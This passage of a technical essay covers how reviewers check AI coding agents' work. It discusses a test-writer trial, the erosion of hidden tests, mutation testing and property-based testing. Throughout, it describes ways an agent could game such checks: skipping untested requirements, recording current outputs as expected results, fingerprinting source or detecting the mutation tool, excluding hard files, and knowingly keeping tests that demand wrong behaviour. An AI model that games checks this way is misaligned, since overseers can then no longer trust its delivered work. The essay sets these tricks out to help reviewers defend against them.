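Sion and April tested separate contexts and separate models directly. They wrote one small Python service for documents and payments, and had models from Mistral and Qwen write two others, for booking rooms and lending equipment. Each service had ten written requirements. The three services had 46 seeded faults in total, each a single local edit that passes the visible tests but breaks the specification.

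The experiment ran five times per service, giving 15 units, and each unit went as follows:

1. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built the service from the specification and the visible tests, and wrote tests of its own.
2. A fresh session of the same model wrote tests from the specification, without seeing the code.
3. With those tests frozen, the fresh session read the code and added more, including some aimed at small deliberate faults that its earlier tests had missed.
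4. The experimenters measured how many of the seeded faults each set of tests detected.

They also tried the second and third steps separately, and tried both with GPT-5.5 as the test writer.

| Who wrote the tests | Seeded faults detected | Extra tokens per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Builder | 85.1% | none |
| Fresh context, specification only | 90.6% | 67,000 |
| Fresh context, specification and code together | 93.7% | 76,000 |
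| Fresh context, specification first, then code | 95.4% | 126,000 |
| GPT-5.5, specification first, then code | 85.1% | 70,000 |

Most faults were easy to catch, whoever wrote the tests. In the main comparison, the builder's tests and the fresh-context tests tied on 34 of the 46 faults, the fresh-context tests did better on 11, and the builder's tests did better on one (*p* = 0.006). On the equipment service, both sets of tests found the same 14 of 15 faults in every run.

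The fresh-context tests did better than the builder's tests on faults in behaviour that the builder had got right but never tested. For example, the payment service accepts a retry key so that repeating a request doesn't charge the customer twice. The builder's code correctly tied this key to the user rather than to one login session. Two of the seeded faults tied such data to the session instead. Over five runs, the fresh-context tests caught these faults six times out of ten, and the builder's tests never caught them.

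The trial therefore supports using a second tester, but it doesn't isolate the effect of a fresh context. The fresh session also spent up to 126,000 extra tokens on testing and got feedback on the faults its tests had missed. A builder with the same budget and feedback might have closed some of the gap. The GPT-5.5 result is just as hard to interpret, because it compares only two models, which may differ in testing skill, and GPT-5.5 used little more than half as many tokens as the other. The result does show that changing the provider doesn't guarantee better detection.

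Writing tests before seeing the code also exposed gaps in the specification. In 91.1% of runs, test writers asked at least one question about something it left open, such as whether an empty retry key is valid. The builder never raised that question. Asking such questions before the build starts would let the customer settle them while changes are still easy to make. Everyone missed some ambiguities, however. For example, no test writer asked whether an administrator may read all documents.

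The main limitation is that all 15 of the builder's programs were correct, so the study could measure how often a gate stops good work but not how many bad programs it stops. The seeded faults are small edits to a complete, working service. A milestone full of stubs might be much easier to catch, or harder if someone had fitted it to the tests.

### False alarms from the test writer

If the fresh-context tests had decided acceptance automatically, they would have blocked a correct program in 14 of the 15 units. Much of this came from a fault in the experimenters' harness, the program that runs the tests. It called every test function without arguments, so any test that needed arguments failed on every program. With the harness repaired, the tests would still have blocked 8 of the 15 correct programs. When Sion and April counted only valid tests, those that the reference implementation passes,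 the number fell to 2.

A team at a real checkpoint should expect closer to 8 than to 2, because it rarely has a reference implementation to separate valid tests from invalid ones. Even the last two blocks were mistakes, caused by tests that required the service to accept passwords made of characters that cannot be encoded. The specification doesn't mention such passwords, and the reference happens to allow them.

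Only 0.7% of the tests in this condition were wrong, but small error rates add up when a gate requires every test to pass. If each of 100 tests has an independent 0.7% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 50%.

One remedy is to let the builder dispute a failure and have the reviewer or a third agent compare the disputed test with the specification. The builder should not have the final say, since a builder with unfinished work also has a reason to want the test removed. In one unit, the builder correctly replied that the tests were failing because the harness had called them without arguments, and it left its code unchanged. A harness should also report a test it cannot run as broken rather than failed.

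### How held-out tests wear out

Even a well-written hidden test suite loses value as the builder receives results from it. Suppose the builder submits a version, is told it failed, changes something and submits again. It never sees a test, but it learns from the results which versions pass. An agent with unlimited runs can collect hundreds of these results.

We can calculate how much this matters in the worst case. Suppose the reviewer draws *n* tests independently at random from real use. A program's true pass rate is the share of all real use that it handles correctly. If the builder gets no replies, the probability that the pass rate on the hidden tests exceeds the true rate by *e* or more is at most exp(−2*ne*²).

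Now suppose the builder gets *b* replies of "passed" or "failed" before it submits its final version. There are 2^*b* possible sequences of replies, and each could lead to a different final version. Adding up the risk over all of them multiplies the bound by 2^*b*. To keep the total risk below *d*, the reviewer needs

*n* ≥ (*b* ln 2 + ln(1/*d*)) / (2*e*²).

For ten replies, a margin of 10 percentage points (*e* = 0.1) and 95% confidence (*d* = 0.05), the formula gives about 500 tests. With no replies it gives 150, and each further reply adds about 35. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) contains both steps of the argument and studies the same problem for data held back to check statistical models. The formula covers only scores that are too high, which is the error that matters at a checkpoint. Keeping the score within *e* of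 the truth in both directions replaces ln(1/*d*) with ln(2/*d*) and takes about 530 tests.

Few milestones have 500 hidden tests. SpecBench averages 93 per task, and if those were random draws, the guaranteed margin would be 13 percentage points before any replies and 23 after ten. Reusing a suite still takes fewer tests than replacing it each time, since a fresh set of 150 for each of 11 versions would require 1,650.

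The formula also overstates how many tests an ordinary checkpoint needs, because the exchange there ends at the first pass. Every reply before that pass must have been "failed", so ten replies allow only 11 possible histories instead of 1,024, and the requirement drops to about 270 tests.

The assumption of random sampling is harder to meet. Tests that an agent invents from a specification are not random draws from real use, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply to them. Random samples can also easily miss rare requests. If one request in a thousand uses a download link, a random sample of 500 has a 61% chance of containing none. A team that cares about deleted documents leaking through links has to write tests for that deliberately, and treat the formula as a guide to how quickly replies use up a suite.

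Dwork and colleagues also designed a procedure, Thresholdout, that keeps a held-out set useful for longer. Applied to a checkpoint, it would compare the visible and held-out pass rates. If the two are close, the builder gets back only the visible rate, which it already knows. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, the builder gets the held-out rate with noise added, and the reviewer counts that answer towards a fixed limit. Once the limit is reached, the reviewer needs to replace the suite.

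The formal guarantee requires too many tests to be practical for software milestones. For ten queries, a budget of one, and the same margin and confidence as before, the formulas require more than 100,000 tests. The procedure also uses up its budget quickly if the hidden tests are simply harder than the visible ones. A checkpoint can still apply the underlying idea by revealing as little as possible when the work is fine and counting the replies that reveal more.

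### What to tell the builder after a failure

A reviewer who says only "failed" preserves the tests but makes failures harder to fix, as Cuadron and Gupta found. The table uses the same counting argument to compare the possible replies for a suite of 500 tests. One bit is the information in a single "passed" or "failed".

| Reply | Most it can reveal | What happens to the suite |
|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 1 bit | All tests stay hidden |
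| Number of tests passed | About 9 bits | All tests stay hidden |
| One counterexample | About 9 bits, plus the case itself | One test becomes visible |
| Names of all failing tests | Up to 500 bits | The guarantee disappears |

Adding tests does not fix the last option, because a larger suite also makes the list longer. At a margin of 10 points, the information leaked through the list grows faster than the protection from the extra tests. After one such list, a high score on the same tests no longer proves much, even though the builder may not have overfit to them.

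A counterexample is a good compromise. In the trial by Sion and April, the builder received the input, the observed behaviour and the violated guarantee, but not the test code or a suggested fix. The exchange ended after three rounds. For the document service, a counterexample might read, "Alice deleted a document, opened its old download link and received the file." A builder can reproduce that and look for the cause, but it can also patch only that link. The reviewer should therefore move the case to the visible suite and check the same guarantee with a different route or document.

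Hidden tests are easier to manage when split into two pools. The reviewer gives the builder counterexamples from one pool and replaces them once the builder has seen them. The other pool decides acceptance. It runs only after the builder has fixed the known failures, and it returns a single verdict. New cases for both pools can come from real requests and production incidents, provided someone checks the expected answers against the specification.

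### When to announce what will be tested

Hiding the tests is not always the best way to get the work done. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) compares high-stakes exams with policing a road. If drivers know where the police are, they slow down there and speed everywhere else. If they don't know, they may slow down everywhere, but only if the risk of a fine is high enough.

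In a simple version of the argument, police cover a share *s* of the road, speeding on one stretch is worth *V* to the driver, and the fine is *K*. If the positions are secret, the expected fine on every stretch is *sK*. If *sK* is greater than *V*, drivers obey the limit everywhere, so secrecy is better. If *sK* is less than *V* but *K* is greater than *V*, secrecy deters nobody, while announcing the positions deters speeding on the stretches the police cover. If *K* is less than *V*, neither policy deters speeding.

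Suppose a milestone has 100 requirements, hidden tests cover 20 of them, and skipping a requirement saves the builder one hour of work. If the builder loses ten hours when it gets caught, the expected loss from skipping a requirement is two hours, so it is better off doing all 100. If it loses only three hours, the expected loss is 36 minutes, and a builder that cares only about its time will skip everything. In that case, announcing which 20 requirements are tested would get those 20 done.

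Hidden tests are a weak deterrent under the common arrangement where the only consequence of failing one is having to do the skipped work after all. The penalty roughly equals the effort saved, so when the tests cover only part of the work, skipping still saves effort on average. Deterring concealment takes either a larger consequence, such as a search through the rest of the milestone for similar gaps, or much wider test coverage.

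Lazear concludes that people who find learning hard need concentrated incentives, which for students means announcing exactly what the test requires. Similarly, a builder that struggles with a checkpoint's task may need precise targets to produce anything useful, much as the builders in Wang and colleagues' study needed visible examples. Vaguer targets suit a builder that can do the whole job.

The comparison is limited because a deployed agent pays no fine and may not weigh consequences at all. The incentive argument applies more directly to human contractors, and to training, where failing a hidden test changes what the model learns to do. For a deployed agent, the main reason to hide tests is that the results are then evidence of how it handles untested cases.

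The reviewer should publish every requirement of a checkpoint and hide only the cases that test it, much as drivers know the speed limit but not where the police are. For the few requirements where any failure is unacceptable, such as never returning a deleted document, the reviewer can also announce that they will test the rule at every milestone, while keeping the users, documents and routes in those tests secret.

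## Mutation testing

Hidden or visible, a test suite helps the reviewer only if it would fail on faulty code. Mutation testing checks this by adding faults on purpose. A mutant is a copy of the program with one small deliberate fault, such as a plus sign changed to a minus sign. The method has four steps:

1. A tool makes many mutants, usually by applying fixed rules to one line at a time.
2. The tool confirms that the tests pass on the original program, then runs them on each mutant.
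3. If at least one test fails on a mutant, the suite has killed it. If every test passes, the mutant survives.
4. Someone reads the survivors. Each is a specific change that the tests would let through.

The mutation score is the share of mutants that the suite kills, leaving out any that don't compile. It measures whether the tests can fail when the delivered program is changed. Because the method uses that program as the standard, the score doesn't show whether the code is right.

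### Five mutants of one function

Suppose the document-sharing service has a function, `can_read`, that decides whether a user may read a document. It returns "user is owner and document not deleted". The table shows five mutants of that line and the result of running each of three tests alone.

| Mutant | Owner reads a live document | Stranger is refused a live document | Owner is refused a deleted document |
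|---|---|---|---|
| Equality reversed | Killed | Killed | Survives |
| "And" changed to "or" | Survives | Killed | Killed |
| "Not" dropped | Killed | Survives | Killed |
| Always true | Survives | Killed | Killed |
| Deletion check removed | Survives | Survives | Killed |

A suite with only the first test kills two of the five mutants, for a score of 40%. The "always true" mutant survives because no test checks for a refusal. Adding the test in which a stranger is refused brings the count to four, and adding the deleted-document test kills the last mutant.

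A perfect score still depends on which mutants the tool happened to make. The first and third tests together kill all five, although neither involves a stranger. A sixth mutant, which removes the ownership check and returns only "document not deleted", lets anyone read any live document, but it passes both of those tests, and only the test in which a stranger is refused kills it.

### What the survivors reveal

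A mutant can survive because no test runs the changed line, or because a test runs it without checking the result. *MuMuTestUp* (2026), a system that updates old tests, treats the first case as needing a new test and the second as needing a stronger assertion. An assertion is the part of a test that compares a result with the expected one.

Coverage, the share of lines or branches that the tests run, can detect only the first problem. In *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) found a model-written suite with 100% line and branch coverage and a mutation score of 4%. In another of their examples, a mutant of a function that checks whether a date is valid rejects the first day of April. The model tended to test day 0 and days from 2 upwards, so it missed the one value that exposes the fault.

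Mocks can hide code from tests too. A mock replaces a real component and returns a fixed answer. If a test of the download page replaces `can_read` with a mock that always returns true, every mutant of `can_read` survives that test. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) examined over 1.2 million commits from 2025 and found that coding agents were more likely than other contributors to add mocks to tests. Mocks have legitimate uses, such as standing in for a payment provider, so a high count alone proves little. Surviving mutants show which mocks have replaced the code the test was supposed to check.

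In the extreme case, a test suite never runs the code. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (Otterson, 2026) describes a project whose existing tests killed none of the 255 mutants in one module because no test imported it.

The permission checker that nothing calls is harder to catch. Its own tests kill its mutants, so its mutation score may be perfect. But tests that send requests to the running service never execute the checker, so all its mutants survive them. To find unconnected code, the reviewer should run these end-to-end tests separately from the tests of individual parts.

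### A wrong program with a perfect score

Suppose the builder writes `can_read` as "user is not Bob and document not deleted". The three visible tests pass because Alice can read her document, Bob can't, and nobody can read a deleted document. The tests also kill all five corresponding mutants, so the mutation score is 100% even though Carol can read every document that hasn't been deleted.

Mutation testing can miss deferred work even more easily, since the tool can only mutate code that exists. A delete function that just returns "success" contains almost nothing to mutate, and an unwritten feature produces no surviving mutants.

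Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, measured how misleading a good mutation score can be when the program is wrong. Five smaller or older language models wrote short Python programs, and the researchers kept 6,066 faults that few tests could trigger. They then built test suites by adding model-written tests until each suite matched the mutation score of the whole pool of tests. These suites triggered about 32% of the faults, meaning that at least one test input made the program behave incorrectly. But a test failed for only 1 to 2% of the faults, because the tests usually accepted the incorrect behaviour.

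Selecting tests by coverage worked about as well, so the extra work of mutation testing brought little benefit there. The faults were deliberately hard, so the low detection rate doesn't apply to ordinary bugs. Still, the tests triggered far more faults than they detected, which shows that the expected answers were the main weakness.

Hamidi and colleagues then hid the code and had models write new expected answers from the task description. Detection rose by around 6.6 percentage points on average, and in the best case from 1% to 28.6%. This supports using a test writer who hasn't seen the code, though most of these hard faults still went undetected. A checkpoint needs held-out tests to check the program and mutation testing to check all the tests, including the held-out ones.

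### How strong are agent-written tests?

Agents can write tests that score well when they can see the code. In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?*, Pasternak, Langley and colleagues (2026) removed the human tests from 240 open-source projects and asked three agents to write replacements. Claude Code's tests killed 82% of mutants, Cursor's 78% and Codex's 72%, while the original human tests killed 63%. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests* (2026) also concludes that Claude's tests are not weaker than human ones.

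The agents' lead over the human tests shrank on larger projects. On projects of 5,000 to 10,000 lines, Codex roughly matched the human suites, and only Claude Code stayed far ahead. Much of the agents' advantage came from writing more tests. Claude Code's tests covered an average of 2.2 lines each, against 8.5 for the human tests. After the researchers emptied the functions being tested, 8 to 14% of the agents' tests still passed, about the same as the 11% for human tests.

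Agents do much worse without the code. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) gave agents detailed specifications of 165 command-line applications and asked for complete test suites. Each application had an average of 74 mutants, each of which broke a single requirement. Claude Opus 5 killed the most mutants (55.5%), followed by GPT-6 Astra (50.1%). The other four models stayed below 40%. Yet when the same models built the applications from the same specifications, their programs passed up to 93% of the reference tests.

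In one case, the specification said a search command accepts several files, and the mutant ignored the second, but GPT-5.6 Sol tested the command with only one. Uncertainty about the specification doesn't seem to explain such gaps, because letting GPT-5.6 Sol run the correct program raised the share of valid tests from 94.4% to 98.4%, but the mutation score only from 37.7% to 38.1%. Its suites were also about 80% smaller than the reference suites.

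These scores are not directly comparable with those of Pasternak and colleagues, who used simple rule-based changes. In TestSuiteBench, 73% of the mutants fail exactly one reference test, so most are narrow faults that a decent suite could miss. But held-out tests also have to be written from a specification, and a reviewer shouldn't assume that an agent's hidden suite is thorough just because nearly all its tests are valid.

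Combining the test suites of Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash raised the kill rate only slightly, from 54% for Opus alone to 59%. Results also depend heavily on the specification. On 30 applications, replacing the detailed specification with the developers' own documentation cut GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 25.5% to 4.0%.

Weak assertions are a common cause of surviving mutants. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tested a mail-processing function on already processed messages. The correct result was zero, which an empty function would also return. A test that required the function to delete or move messages would have distinguished the working function from an empty one.

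### Writing tests against the survivors

Because each surviving mutant shows a specific gap in the tests, an agent can write a test for it. Otterson tested a loop that does this. Claude Sonnet 5 first wrote a test suite for a Python module, then, acting as critic, received the surviving mutants and wrote tests to kill them. The loop ended after four rounds, or earlier if no mutants remained or two rounds in a row killed no more. Only the test results decided whether a mutant was dead, so no model graded another's work.

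Otterson published the study's hypotheses and analysis plan before the paid runs. The study covered four modules, with five starting suites for each. The critic killed an average of 78% of the mutants that the starting suites had left alive, with a 95% interval from 59% to 94%. Results ranged from 50% to 99% across modules. The average is a rough guide to what another team would get, because there were only four modules and two came from Otterson's own projects.

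The critic rounds killed 457 more mutants for $11.14, or about 2.4 cents each. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra as the critic instead, each kill cost about 0.4 cents, mainly because its replies were much shorter. It also killed a larger share of the survivors, by 18 percentage points on average. But 59% of the difference in kills came from a single run in which Claude's reply exceeded the output limit.

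The same kind of failure had already produced a false result in Otterson's first experiment. The software running the experiment cut off Claude's longer replies at 16,000 tokens without warning, rejected the incomplete test files and recorded zero kills for them. With those zeros included, the original analysis found 217 mutants that GPT killed and Claude missed, and none that Claude killed and GPT missed (*p* = 9.5 × 10⁻⁶⁶). After Otterson corrected the limit and reran the affected cases where possible, the difference fell to five mutants against none (*p* = 0.06). The 78% figure comes from the second experiment, which used the corrected software.

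*Test vs Mutant* (Chang, Fang et al., 2026) tested whether killing mutants helps catch real bugs. In the paper's system, AdverTest, one agent writes tests and another writes mutants designed to evade them. Its suites detected 66.6% of 200 past bugs in Java projects, at a cost of $0.27 per method. EvoSuite, an older tool that searches for tests with high coverage, achieved the highest coverage in the comparison but detected only 44.4% of the bugs.

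A smaller experiment on 50 bugs, using a weaker model, compared different kinds of feedback to the test writer:

| Feedback to the test writer | Bugs detected |
|---|---|
| None, one round only | 26% |
| Lines that no test reached | 34% |
| Notice that mutants survived, without details | 40% |
| Details of surviving rule-based mutants | 46% |
| Details of surviving model-written mutants | 54% |

Each bug counts for two percentage points, so the last two rows differ by only four bugs. The advantage of mutant details over coverage feedback is more convincing.

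All these tests came from the repaired version of each program, and the researchers used the buggy version only for scoring. The results therefore show how well the tests would catch a bug introduced later. At a checkpoint, however, the fault is often already in the delivered code when the tests are written.

That difference also affects which tests to keep. Otterson's loop discarded any new test that failed on the original program, which makes sense if that program is correct. At a checkpoint, such a test may have exposed a real fault, so the reviewer should compare it with the specification before discarding it.

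### Equivalent mutants and the 100% target

Some mutants, called equivalent mutants, behave exactly like the original program, so no valid test can kill them. For example, a function might find the latest deletion time by replacing its current answer whenever it meets a later time. A mutant that changes the comparison from `>` to `>=` will sometimes replace a time with an identical one, which leaves the answer the same. No general procedure can identify every equivalent mutant, because whether two programs always behave alike is undecidable.

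Estimates differ on how common equivalent mutants are. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (Kiele, Saad and colleagues, 2026) cites a range of 5 to 20%. Chang and colleagues put the rate among AdverTest's mutants at 3.45%, and *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) treats it as negligible. Even a small share of all mutants can be a large share of the survivors. If 5 of 100 mutants are equivalent, they make up one in eight survivors when a suite kills 60 mutants, and half when it kills 90.

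A target of 100% is therefore often impossible to meet honestly. It also encourages the builder to write tests for harmless changes, such as the wording of a log message, and those tests break whenever someone edits the message. A better rule is to require the builder to address every survivor in the most important code by adding a test, removing code that serves no purpose, or explaining why the mutant is equivalent.

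The reviewer should check some of those explanations. In one of Otterson's modules, Claude killed exactly 5 of the 10 remaining mutants in each of five runs, but none of the 10 was equivalent, since GPT killed them all in four of its five runs.

### Raising the score without better tests

The easiest way for a builder to get a high mutation score is to run the program and record its current outputs as the expected results. Almost any mutant that changes an output then fails the tests, and so does any future repair of an existing fault.

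Agents sometimes knowingly keep tests that require wrong behaviour. Pasternak and colleagues examined 675 records of Codex writing tests and found faulty expected results in 11.1% of them. In some, the agent had recognised that the program's behaviour was wrong but kept the test anyway. The remedy is to have someone who hasn't seen the code derive the expected results from the specification, and to label each important test with the requirement it checks.

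A cruder trick is to test the source code instead of its behaviour. A test that compares the program file with a stored fingerprint fails on every mutant, including the equivalent ones. Otterson notes that a generated test could also detect signs of the mutation software, such as its file paths. To catch both tricks, the reviewer can run the suite inside the mutation software on a version of the program with harmless changes, such as renamed internal variables. A test that fails on this version depends on the wording of the code or on the testing environment.

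A builder that controls the settings can also leave difficult files out of the mutation run. The reviewer should choose the files and keep the settings where the builder can't edit them.

### Do the mutants resemble real faults?

Rule-based mutants are often too simple. A real programmer is more likely to confuse the number of rows in a table with the number of columns than to swap a plus for a minus. Wang, Deng and colleagues' system, SMART, makes mutants that resemble real mistakes by showing a model similar bugs from past projects. In their evaluation on 1,991 real Java bugs, SMART scored 92.6% on a measure of whether tests that expose a real bug also detect its mutants, compared with 57.9% and 32.0% for two earlier model-based methods.

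The resemblance was weaker when they compared exactly which tests failed. Let *M* be the set of tests that fail on the mutant and *B* the set that fail on the real bug. Their similarity measure, the Ochiai coefficient, is

|*M* ∩ *B*| / √(|*M*| · |*B*|).

It equals 1 if the same tests fail on both and 0 if no test fails on both. SMART averaged 0.38, compared with 0.26 for the better of the earlier methods, so its mutants usually overlap with real bugs but don't closely reproduce them.

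Those were bugs in existing Java benchmarks, and agents may make different mistakes. Hamidi and colleagues suggest this is one reason rule-based mutants gave so little guidance on model-written code. Their experiment can't separate that explanation from the effect of wrong expected answers, so it is still unclear how well mutants represent agents' faults.

Kiele and colleagues instead designed mutants around the existing tests. They gave a model a correct Python function with its tests and asked it to add a subtle fault that all the tests would miss. They then used a much larger hidden suite to check whether the result was faulty. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 144 of 164 functions (88%), but on only 12% when it couldn't see the tests. Four percent of the mutants made by mutmut, a rule-based tool, passed the original tests and failed the hidden ones.

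The faults were no subtler than those from the other methods, but far fewer attempts were wasted. One model took about 37 seconds per useful mutant and mutmut took 54, but the model also incurred usage fees. Seeing the tests gave Gemini less of an advantage when it could retry after a failure. Its success rate was then 98% with the tests and 84% without them.

Each of these test-aware mutants is a wrong program that a checkpoint using the current tests would accept. The functions in this study were short and had about eight tests each, so the success rate may differ on a large service. A reviewer can still ask a separate agent for ten such mutants of the permission code and add a held-out test for each mutant that violates the specification.

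### What it costs

Computing time grows with the number of mutants and the time each test run takes. Suppose a milestone has 10,000 lines, one mutant for every five lines and a test suite that takes three minutes. Testing all 2,000 mutants would take 100 hours on one machine. Testing a random sample of 120 would take six hours and estimate the mutation score to within about 9 percentage points, with 95% confidence. Running only the tests that reach each changed line would save more time.

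Large companies had to limit mutation testing long before coding agents became common. Kiele and colleagues note that calculating a mutation score for Google's two billion lines of code was generally infeasible. Google instead showed developers individual mutants during code review, when they were already looking at the changed lines. Kiele and colleagues also cite a cost-benefit analysis in which Google's researchers argued for selecting "productive" mutants, which lead to useful tests, over trying to kill every mutant.

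Meta's ACH, described in 2025, narrowed the selection further. It made relatively few mutants, each representing a particular concern such as a privacy fault, in apps including WhatsApp and Instagram. According to Otterson, one agent wrote the faults, a second looked for equivalent mutants, and a third wrote tests to catch the rest, all using the same underlying model. An automatic filter checked the tests before anyone adopted them.

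Selective mutation also suits a checkpoint. In the document service, a reviewer might mutate every changed line that controls access or deletion and only a sample of the rest. Reading 30 surviving mutants at two minutes each takes an hour, so the reviewer's time can easily become a bigger constraint than money. Otterson's critics spent a few cents or less on each kill.

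## Property-based testing

A surviving mutant often points to an input that nobody thought to test. In property-based testing, the tester writes a general rule and lets a program choose the inputs. A test of this kind has three parts:

- The property is a statement that must hold for every valid input. For a sorting function, one property is that the output is in order.
- The generator produces valid inputs at random, such as lists of numbers of different lengths, including the empty list.
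- The oracle checks each output against the property.

Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, put this in symbols. Let *f* be the program, *pre*(*x*) the condition that makes an input *x* valid, and *P* the property. The claim under test is that *P*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) holds whenever *pre*(*x*) does. A run tries only a sample of inputs, so passing doesn't prove the claim, but one counterexample disproves it. A failure is a false alarm if the input was invalid or the specification doesn't require the property.

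### From a random failure to a small one

Random inputs are often long and hard to read, so when one makes a test fail, the tool shrinks it. It tries simpler versions, such as a list with one element removed or one number closer to zero, and keeps any version that still fails. It stops when every simpler version passes. Hughes (2020), in *How to Specify It!*, demonstrates this with the false claim that reversing a list leaves it unchanged. Whichever random list first disproves the claim, the tool almost always reports [0, 1], because a counterexample needs two different elements and these are the smallest.

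The method goes back to *QuickCheck* (Claessen and Hughes, 2000), a Haskell module of about 300 lines. By default it tried each property on 100 random inputs. An early user, Andy Gill, added a form of shrinking after finding large counterexamples hard to understand. Many other languages now have similar tools, and the best known for Python is Hypothesis.

### Example tests, fuzzing and reference programs

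An example-based test checks one input against its expected output. *Teralizer* (2025) describes a mutated absolute-value function that returns a negative number for every positive input. A test that the absolute value of 0 is 0 still passes, but a property-based test that the result is never negative fails as soon as the generator draws a positive number.

Fuzzing also feeds a program large numbers of generated inputs, but most fuzzers look only for crashes and hangs. They would miss a bug that makes a document service show Alice's document to Carol.

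Another approach is to run a second program on the same inputs and check that the outputs match, which can be a very strong property. Claessen and Hughes found three bugs by comparing two methods they had written for finding contradictions in logical formulas, one simple and one more complicated. But somebody has to supply the second program, and it may contain the same mistake as the first. Many properties, such as "reversing a list twice gives back the original", can be tested without a second program.

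### Why memorised answers don't help

The builder can know the property without knowing the inputs. The lookup table passed off as a C compiler, for instance, would fail on almost any freshly generated program. The inputs stay hidden only if the reviewer generates them after the builder hands in the work, using a new random seed (the number that determines the generator's choices). If the builder can run the test with the same seed, they can see the inputs before handing in the work, as with any visible test.

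*PropR* (Gissurarson, Applis and colleagues, 2022), a study of automatic program repair, found that repairs guided by properties overfitted less often than repairs guided by unit tests.

As with held-out tests, the more cases the reviewer draws, the less likely a fault is to escape. If a fault affects a fraction *q* of the inputs the generator produces, *r* independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − *q*)^*r*. For *q* = 0.01, the fault escapes 100 draws 37% of the time and 500 draws 0.7% of the time. Reducing this probability to 5% takes about 3/*q* draws, or about 30,000 for a fault that affects one input in 10,000.

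Fresh inputs also avoid much of the reliability loss that comes from reusing a fixed held-out suite. Suppose the builder submits ten versions, each wrong on at least 1% of generated inputs, and the reviewer tests each on 500 new inputs. The chance that any of them passes is at most 6.6%, however much the builder learned from earlier failures. The reviewer can therefore show the builder every counterexample.

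But *q* depends on the generator, which may produce the important inputs far less often than real users do. Hughes illustrates this with the false claim that two randomly chosen numbers always differ. If the generator chose evenly among all 64-bit integers, the test would practically never find two equal numbers. QuickCheck's standard generator produces an equal pair 3.3% of the time, and one that favours small numbers does so 9.3% of the time. Over 100 draws, switching from the first to the second cuts the chance of missing the error from 3.5% to less than 0.01%.

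Claessen and Hughes found a similar problem in a test of a function that inserts a number into a sorted list. The test drew random lists and discarded the unsorted ones, which left mostly very short lists. In one run of 100 passing tests, only 19 used a list with more than one element. A reviewer should check what the generator produced before trusting the number of passes.

### A compressor that compresses nothing

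Suppose a milestone requires a lossless file compressor. The obvious property to test is that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original. If the builder delivers `compress` and `decompress` functions that both return their input unchanged, the property holds for every file, so no amount of random testing will expose the fake. Hughes points out that a `reverse` function that does nothing likewise passes the test of reversing a list twice, although a single example test on [1, 2, 3] would catch it.

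A correct compressor would fail a test that requires every output to be shorter than its input, because no lossless compressor can shorten every file. There are 2^*n* possible files of *n* bits and only 2^*n* − 1 shorter ones, so at least two files would share an output, and `decompress` could not recover both.

A fair size rule applies only to files that are clearly compressible. For example, the generator could repeat a random 100-byte block 1,000 times, and the property could require the output to be at most a tenth as long as the input. A compressor that does nothing would fail on the first generated file.

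A builder could still satisfy both rules by saving the original file on disk and returning a short ID for `decompress` to look up. Running `decompress` on a separate machine, with only the compressed output, prevents this. A compressor that recognises exact repeats and copies everything else would still pass, so the test also needs a size target on a held-out sample of real files.

Code can satisfy a weak property without doing the intended work. Test writers can find such solutions by asking what program would satisfy the property with the least work. For example, a sorting function that always returns an empty list satisfies "the output is in order". Requiring the output to contain exactly the same elements as the input rules out that function. Together, the two properties define sorting completely, but few features have such a short complete definition.

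Hughes measured how much the kind of property matters by planting eight bugs in a search tree, which stores values under ordered keys.

| Kind of property | Example for the tree | Bugs caught | Average tests to failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | The keys stay in order | 3 of 8 | Not given |
| Postcondition | A key just inserted can be found | 8 of 8 | 77 |
| Metamorphic (compares related calls) | Inserting two different keys in either order gives the same contents | 8 of 8 | 56 |
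| Model-based | The contents match a plain sorted list after the same operation | 8 of 8 | 5.8 |

Each bug count covers all the properties of one kind, and the averages exclude one bug that corrupted the test inputs. Validity properties did worst, and they are the easiest to satisfy with fake work, since code that always returns an empty tree passes them all. Model-based properties were by far the fastest. The test covered one small data structure, and the tester chose the bugs, so the ranking is more useful than the exact numbers.

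### Sequences of operations in the document service

In the document service, many faults depend on what happened earlier, so the generator should produce sequences of operations. Once the second milestone adds sharing, these are create, share, delete and read. The test keeps its own simple record of each document's text, its owner, the people the owner has shared it with, and whether the owner has deleted it. The property is:

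*A read returns the document's text if the document exists, nobody has deleted it, and the reader is its owner or someone the owner shared it with. Any other read returns none of the text.*

Without the first sentence, a service that refuses everybody would pass. The test then works as follows:

1. The generator draws up to 30 operations involving three users and two documents. Each read takes a random route, such as a direct request, a list or a download link.
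2. The test sends each operation to the running service and updates its own record.
3. After every read, the test compares the service's answer with the record.

If the service refuses only Bob, the failure shrinks to two steps: Alice creates a document, and Carol reads it. The permission checker that nothing calls produces the same two-step failure. A stubbed delete function takes three steps to expose, because Alice has to create the document, delete it and read it again. A less obvious fault might shrink to four steps, in which Alice creates a document, shares it with Carol and deletes it, and then Carol opens her old download link.

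The test uses few users and documents so that random operations often hit the same ones. A random read hits a particular deleted document half the time if there are two documents, but only once in a thousand tries if there are a thousand.

The generator lets only owners share or delete, because the specification doesn't cover Carol trying to share Alice's document.

As a shortcut, testers sometimes discard any operation that the program rejects. Naziri and colleagues describe a database test that does this and therefore can't detect a server that wrongly rejects valid queries. At a checkpoint, a share function that always returns an error could pass such a test. The reviewer should count unexpected rejections as failures and check how many inputs the test discarded.

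### Tests that cannot fail

If the test uses the service's own `can_read` function to determine who may read a document, any fault in that function changes the actual and expected answers in the same way, so the test passes on every input.

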